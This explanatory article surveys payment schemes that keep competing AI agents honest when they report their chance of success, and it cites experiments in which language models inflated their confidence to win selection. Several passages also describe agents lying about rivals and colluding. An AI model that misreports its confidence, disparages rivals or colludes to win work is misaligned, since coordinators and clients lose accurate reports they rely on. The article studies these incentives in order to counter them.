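Agent B's report of 0.95 may be an honest mistake or an attempt to get the job. A coordinator can sometimes tell which by changing whether the report affects who gets the job. An agent that believes 0.95 will report it either way, while an agent that inflates strategically will lower its report when it has nothing to gain.

Recalibration corrects honest errors, but agents can still misreport strategically. In the version of the example where A succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 65% of hard ones, accurate reports would send the hard tasks to C, which succeeds on 70% of both kinds. If A instead reports 0.95 on everything, the coordinator will learn from A's record to treat 0.95 as 0.80. A then wins every task, and the coordinator loses $1.00 on each hard one.

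### Why a proper score isn't enough

A proper score makes an agent's true belief its best report, as long as the score is all the agent cares about. Suppose the coordinator pays each agent η · (1 − (r − y)²), where r is the report, y is the outcome and η is the weight of the score in dollars. An agent that overstates its belief by d expects to lose η · d². If overstating also gets it selected, and selection is worth b, it gains from overstating whenever

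b > η · d².

Suppose C knows that its true success rate is 0.70. If it reports this honestly, it loses to A, but it would win if it reported just over 0.75. If winning is worth $0.50 to C and η is $10, overstating its rate by 0.05 costs C only 2.5 cents in expected score. The coordinator would have to raise η to $200 to deter C. C would then lose $98 in score every time it honestly reported 0.70 and failed, on a task worth $10. If C were only 0.01 short of winning, η would have to be $5,000.

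Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that no finite weight on the scoring penalty is enough to ensure honest reporting in every case. A small overstatement can win an agent the full benefit of selection while incurring almost no penalty. The logarithmic score has the same weakness, because any smooth proper score is nearly flat around the agent's true belief.

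### Paying for the result

A better approach is to change what the agent gets for being selected. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) starts with two schemes that fail. The first pays a fixed reward for success, so an agent with no costs does best to report a probability of 1. The second is the standard method in economics, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which pays the winner the amount by which its participation raises the value that everyone else expects. But the coordinator would have to compute that amount from the winner's own report. If B reports 1, it appears to produce $10, compared with a net $6.50 from A, so B gets $3.50 whether or not it succeeds. B then makes a profit of $2.50, even if it knows it will fail 40% of the time.

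Porter and colleagues replace the reported probability with the actual result. The winner gets

V · y − h,

where V is the value of the task and h is the highest net value that any rival reported (or zero if none is positive). Chen and colleagues built their auction on this payment, with an evaluator's verdict in place of the true result. As in that auction, B gets $3.50 for a success, pays $6.50 for a failure and loses $1.50 per task on average, the value lost by not using A.

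An agent does best by reporting honestly, for the same reason as in Chen and colleagues' auction. The winner's expected profit is its true net value, V · p − c, minus h, and its own report can't change h. Overstating changes the outcome only when the agent's true net value is below h, and then it wins a task on which it expects to lose money. Understating changes the outcome only when its true net value is above h, and then it misses a profit.

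The coordinator gets h whether the task succeeds or fails, so the winner carries all the risk. If all three agents report honestly, A wins and h is C's $6.00. A then gets $4.00 for a success and pays $6.00 for a failure, for an average profit of $0.50 after costs. The standard deviation is $4.00 per task, so A has about a 9% chance of having lost money overall after 100 tasks. The proof assumes that agents care only about average profit, not this risk. But the winner has good reason to try hard, because it is $10 better off if the task succeeds than if it fails.

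These payments deter B only if it knows it is exaggerating. If B honestly believes 0.95, it expects a profit and still enters. The coordinator could correct B's reports before ranking them, but an agent that knew about the correction would then do best to report whatever number the coordinator would convert into its actual belief, rather than the belief itself. Showing B its own record is safer because the record can change B's belief without changing how the coordinator uses the report.

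The payments also work for several separate tasks, but not as well when the value of one task depends on another. Suppose two agents each do half of a job, and the coordinator gets $10 only if both halves succeed. Without either agent the job is worth nothing, so each can claim nearly $10, and the coordinator may pay almost $20 for a $10 result. Porter and colleagues prove that, in general, no payment rule for such jobs can do all of the following:

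- make honesty each agent's best choice, whatever the others report;
- choose the most valuable assignment;
- protect honest agents from an expected loss;
- protect the coordinator from an expected loss.

If one agent's failure also prevents the next from starting, as in many handoffs, Porter and colleagues can make honesty an agent's best strategy only when the other agents are honest too, even if the coordinator gives up its protection against losses. They also show that the coordinator can avoid expected losses if it can verify each agent's costs after the work. For AI agents, records of token use might allow that verification.

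### Letting agents report on each other

An agent and a coordinator may also disagree about what counts as success. In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) give the example of a company that thinks its rendered images are good enough for a film, while its client disagrees. They have agents report on each other as well as on themselves. The coordinator combines all the reports about an agent into one trust score, for instance a weighted average. If A and C both give B a 0.60 chance of success and B gives itself 0.95, the equally weighted average is 0.72. B then appears to be worth $6.17, and A keeps the task if all three agents rate A at 0.80.

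This gives agents a new way to cheat, by making a rival look bad. In an example from Ramchurn and colleagues, a task is worth $1, attempts cost nothing, and each agent's trust score is the average of two agents' reports. The first agent has a score of 0.7 and the second has 0.8, so the second should win. The first agent believes the second is certain to succeed, but it can report that the second has no chance. The second agent's score then falls to 0.3, and the first agent wins.

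Porter and colleagues' payment doesn't prevent this. A natural extension computes h without the winner's reports, which leaves only the second agent's report of 0.6 about itself. The first agent then expects 70 cents from the task and pays 60 cents, so it makes 10 cents by lying and nothing by being honest.

Ramchurn and colleagues solve the problem by paying the losers too. When the task succeeds, the winner gets the task's full value, and each loser gets that value minus the winner's reported cost. When it fails, the winner gets nothing and each loser pays the winner's reported cost. The coordinator also charges every agent an amount that doesn't depend on that agent's own reports. Each agent's expected profit is then the task's expected net value minus that charge, so every agent wants the best agent to win.

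This can be expensive. If A does the task and there are no charges, the coordinator pays the three agents $21 on average for work worth $8. Higher charges reduce the bill but may deter agents from taking part. In a version of the two-agent example where every reported chance is between 0.6 and 0.8, charging each agent 60 cents keeps the average bill at or below 40 cents. To attract agents with a 0.3 chance as well, the coordinator must cut the charge to 30 cents, and could then pay $1.00 on average for a result worth 80 cents.

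Whether payments keep agents honest also depends on how the coordinator combines their reports. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, show that payments based on verified results do so if and only if the trust score is multilinear, meaning that it changes linearly with each report when the others stay fixed. A weighted average meets this condition, but adding up log-odds, the best way to combine independent votes, doesn't.

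### Compensating agents for their stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, keeps the proper score and removes the forecaster's interest in the decision. In one example, a mayor uses a rain forecast to decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or rent a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's rule pays the forecaster

proper score − its benefit from the decision taken.

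The forecaster still gets the benefit from the decision itself, which cancels the deduction and leaves only the score. In the earlier example, the coordinator would deduct $0.50 from C's score payment whenever it selected C. C would then have no reason to report 0.75 instead of 0.70. Boutilier proves that only rules of this form make honest reporting best for a forecaster with a known stake.

A forecaster might prefer not to take part, especially if it expects to get the decision it wants anyway. To ensure that it takes part, the coordinator may have to pay it as much as the largest difference the decision could make to it. Boutilier therefore recommends forecasters who have little at stake or who want the same decision as the coordinator. Agents that compete for work by forecasting their own success usually meet neither condition.

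The coordinator also has to know how much the agent stands to gain. If it knows each benefit only to within δ, an agent can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. But even a small error can change the decision near a cut-off. With η at $10, if the coordinator underestimates C's benefit by 5 cents, C can profit from overstating by up to 0.07, which is enough to overtake A. Small overstatements change the decision only when the options are close in value, which limits the coordinator's loss. An overstatement of 0.07 on a $10 task costs it at most 71 cents, and 50 cents in this case.

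Keeping the selection rule secret also helps, but an agent can still roughly guess the cut-off and inflate its report when it thinks it is close.

### The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism

Boutilier's model assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the coordinator decides, as it does with the weather. But a coordinator that uses only some of its agents' work may never check the rest. Zhou and colleagues address this with the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM), which combines Boutilier's compensation, a payment like Porter's, and random checks.

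In their setting, each agent has already found some material, such as web documents, and reports the probability that it is relevant. The coordinator gives a few ranked places to the agents with the highest reports. The payment to each agent has four parts:

| Part | Effect on the agent's payment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Subtracts its benefit from being selected | Removes the direct reward for inflating |
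| Displacement charge | Subtracts the reported value that other agents lose because it takes part | Makes it pay for pushing out better material |
| Credit for the result | Adds the value of its place if its material is relevant | Rewards it for taking a place that it deserves |
| Proper score | Adds η · (1 − (r − y)²) | Makes its exact belief the only best report |

The last two parts depend on whether the material is relevant, so the coordinator pays them only to agents it audits. It audits each agent with probability ε and divides these payments by ε. With ε = 0.3, an audited agent gets 3.33 times the usual amount, which makes up on average for the rounds without an audit. The audits have to be random and include agents that the coordinator didn't select, because otherwise an agent's report could affect its chance of an audit.

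Suppose there is one place worth 1, η is also 1, and A and C believe their material has a 0.80 and 0.70 chance of being relevant, respectively. If C reports 0.81, it takes the place from A. C's average credit is 0.70 and its charge is 0.80, so it loses 0.10. It also loses 0.11² ≈ 0.012 in score because it overstated its belief by 0.11. Boutilier's rule includes only the second loss, so the penalty for this lie is about nine times as large under APSM. The difference is greatest for small overstatements, which a proper score hardly punishes.

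The general proof resembles Porter's. Apart from the score and a term that the agent can't affect, an agent's expected payoff is the total value of the places, calculated from its own true belief and the other agents' reports. The coordinator maximizes this same total when the agent is honest. Without the score, any report that leads to the same selection is equally good. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the range of equally good reports was 0.46 wide on average. In one case, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without lowering its expected payoff, but with the score its only best report is 0.165.

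### How language models responded

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether language models inflate their confidence, using 200 web-search questions from AgentWebBench with six agents per question competing for two places. The agents used two small Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent's material, evidence and initial confidence stayed fixed while the same model reported its confidence again under different payoffs. The last column covers agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection.

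| Payoff described to the model | Average change in confidence | Agents that moved above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection and a proper score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Since only the payoff changed, this is good evidence of strategic inflation and not just honest overconfidence. The proper score reduced the average inflation by two thirds, but about half the agents still moved their reports above the cut-off, as the threshold argument would suggest. Confidence also varied a lot when agents were asked again with no payoff, moving an average of 0.185 up or down from the initial report.

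In a second test, a calculator showed the model its expected payoff from each possible report but didn't identify the best one. The model still chose which report to make.

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that moved above the cut-off | Same selection as honest reports | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% | 0.729 |
| Boutilier's rule | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 0.412 |
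| APSM | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 0.403 |

With the proper score alone, more agents moved above the cut-off than in the first test. The prompts differed, but a likely reason is that the calculator made the gains from inflating easier to see. If so, more capable agents may be harder to keep honest with a score alone.

Both of the other rules nearly eliminated inflation, but the task was easy. The model only had to pick the option with the highest payoff, which under either rule was its initial confidence. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether models report honestly under these rules without a calculator.

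APSM didn't clearly beat Boutilier's rule here. Fewer agents moved above the cut-off under APSM, but its selection matched the one from honest reports 7 percentage points less often (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). APSM's better Brier score doesn't show that agents were more honest, because fully honest reports would have scored 0.414. That is much worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always reporting 0.5, so these agents' honest beliefs were badly wrong.

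The evidence for APSM comes mainly from simulations in which a program chose each report. When the program computed payoffs exactly, both APSM and Boutilier's rule produced honest reports. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the payoffs, Boutilier's rule led to the wrong selection 18.6% of the time and APSM 11.2%. Boutilier's rule needed a score weight about eight times as large to do as well as APSM, which would make the payments far more variable.

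Having the agents deliberate before reporting improved the Brier score of their beliefs from 0.414 to 0.198, but retrieval quality fell from 0.453 to 0.364, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top five documents. The agents' probabilities became more accurate on average but less useful for choosing between agents. When agents inflated their reports under a proper score, quality fell further, to 0.301. APSM brought it back to 0.364 but couldn't recover the information lost in deliberation.

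### Fines, audits and collusion

Payments like Porter's require agents to pay when they fail, and Porter and colleagues say they don't know how to avoid this. Waiving the fine brings back the incentive to lie. If B gets $3.50 for a success and pays nothing for a failure, it makes an average profit of $1.10 by claiming 0.95, even if it knows its success rate is 0.60. An agent with no money has the same incentive unless it has paid a deposit. Paying every agent enough in advance to cover its possible losses would also work, but Porter and colleagues consider the cost unacceptable.

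Rare audits save work but make payments erratic. Compared with full auditing, a 10% chance of an audit made the variance of APSM's payments 15 times as high on the web-search questions and 30 times as high on a set of database faults. The coordinator audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. Erratic payments don't matter to an agent that cares only about its average payoff, but a small company might not be able to wait for the occasional large payment.

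Audits cost more when agents forecast their success before doing any work, because the coordinator has to run an agent to find out whether it would have succeeded. Running B and C on a random 10% of tasks would cost an average of $0.20 per task. A's advantage over C is $0.50, so the audits would use up a large part of the benefit of choosing the right agent.

None of these guarantees applies to agents that collude. Under Porter's payments with honest reports, A's average profit is $0.50. If C agrees to stay out, B becomes the best rival, with a net value of $5.00, and A's profit rises to $1.50. The extra $1.00 comes from the coordinator, and A can share it with C. If B stays out as well, the coordinator gets nothing from the task on average. An owner of several competing agents could do this without anyone else's agreement.

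APSM also requires the coordinator to know exactly what selection is worth to an agent. In simulations, APSM and Boutilier's rule both matched the honest selection 100% of the time when the coordinator assumed the correct benefit. When the true benefit was 5% higher or lower than assumed, APSM matched it only 46.5% of the time and Boutilier's rule about 15%. Real benefits would be much harder to estimate, because winning a task might bring an agent's owner future customers or useful data whose value the coordinator can't observe.

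### Do payments affect language models?

An AI agent doesn't usually own money, so a payment can change its reports only indirectly. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the models responded to payoffs described in their prompt. This shows that they can act on a stated incentive, but not that they would respond to an unstated one. They may not always follow a stated incentive either. In Todasco's betting experiment, models varied their stakes even though betting the maximum had the highest expected payoff.

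Payments could have a stronger effect through training. If a developer uses them as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model can learn to report in whatever way earns the most reward, even if it is never told the payment rule. An agent's owner could also respond to real profits and losses by changing its prompt or replacing its model. Reported confidence could become inflated in the same way if owners keep the versions of their agents that win the most work.

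When one organisation runs all the agents, it may be able to avoid the problem by asking for confidence in a prompt that doesn't mention selection. In Zhou and colleagues' test, no agent moved above the cut-off when prompted this way. The organisation would also have to avoid training its agents to win selection. Payments are more useful when the agents belong to outside companies, because the coordinator can't control their prompts or what their training rewards.
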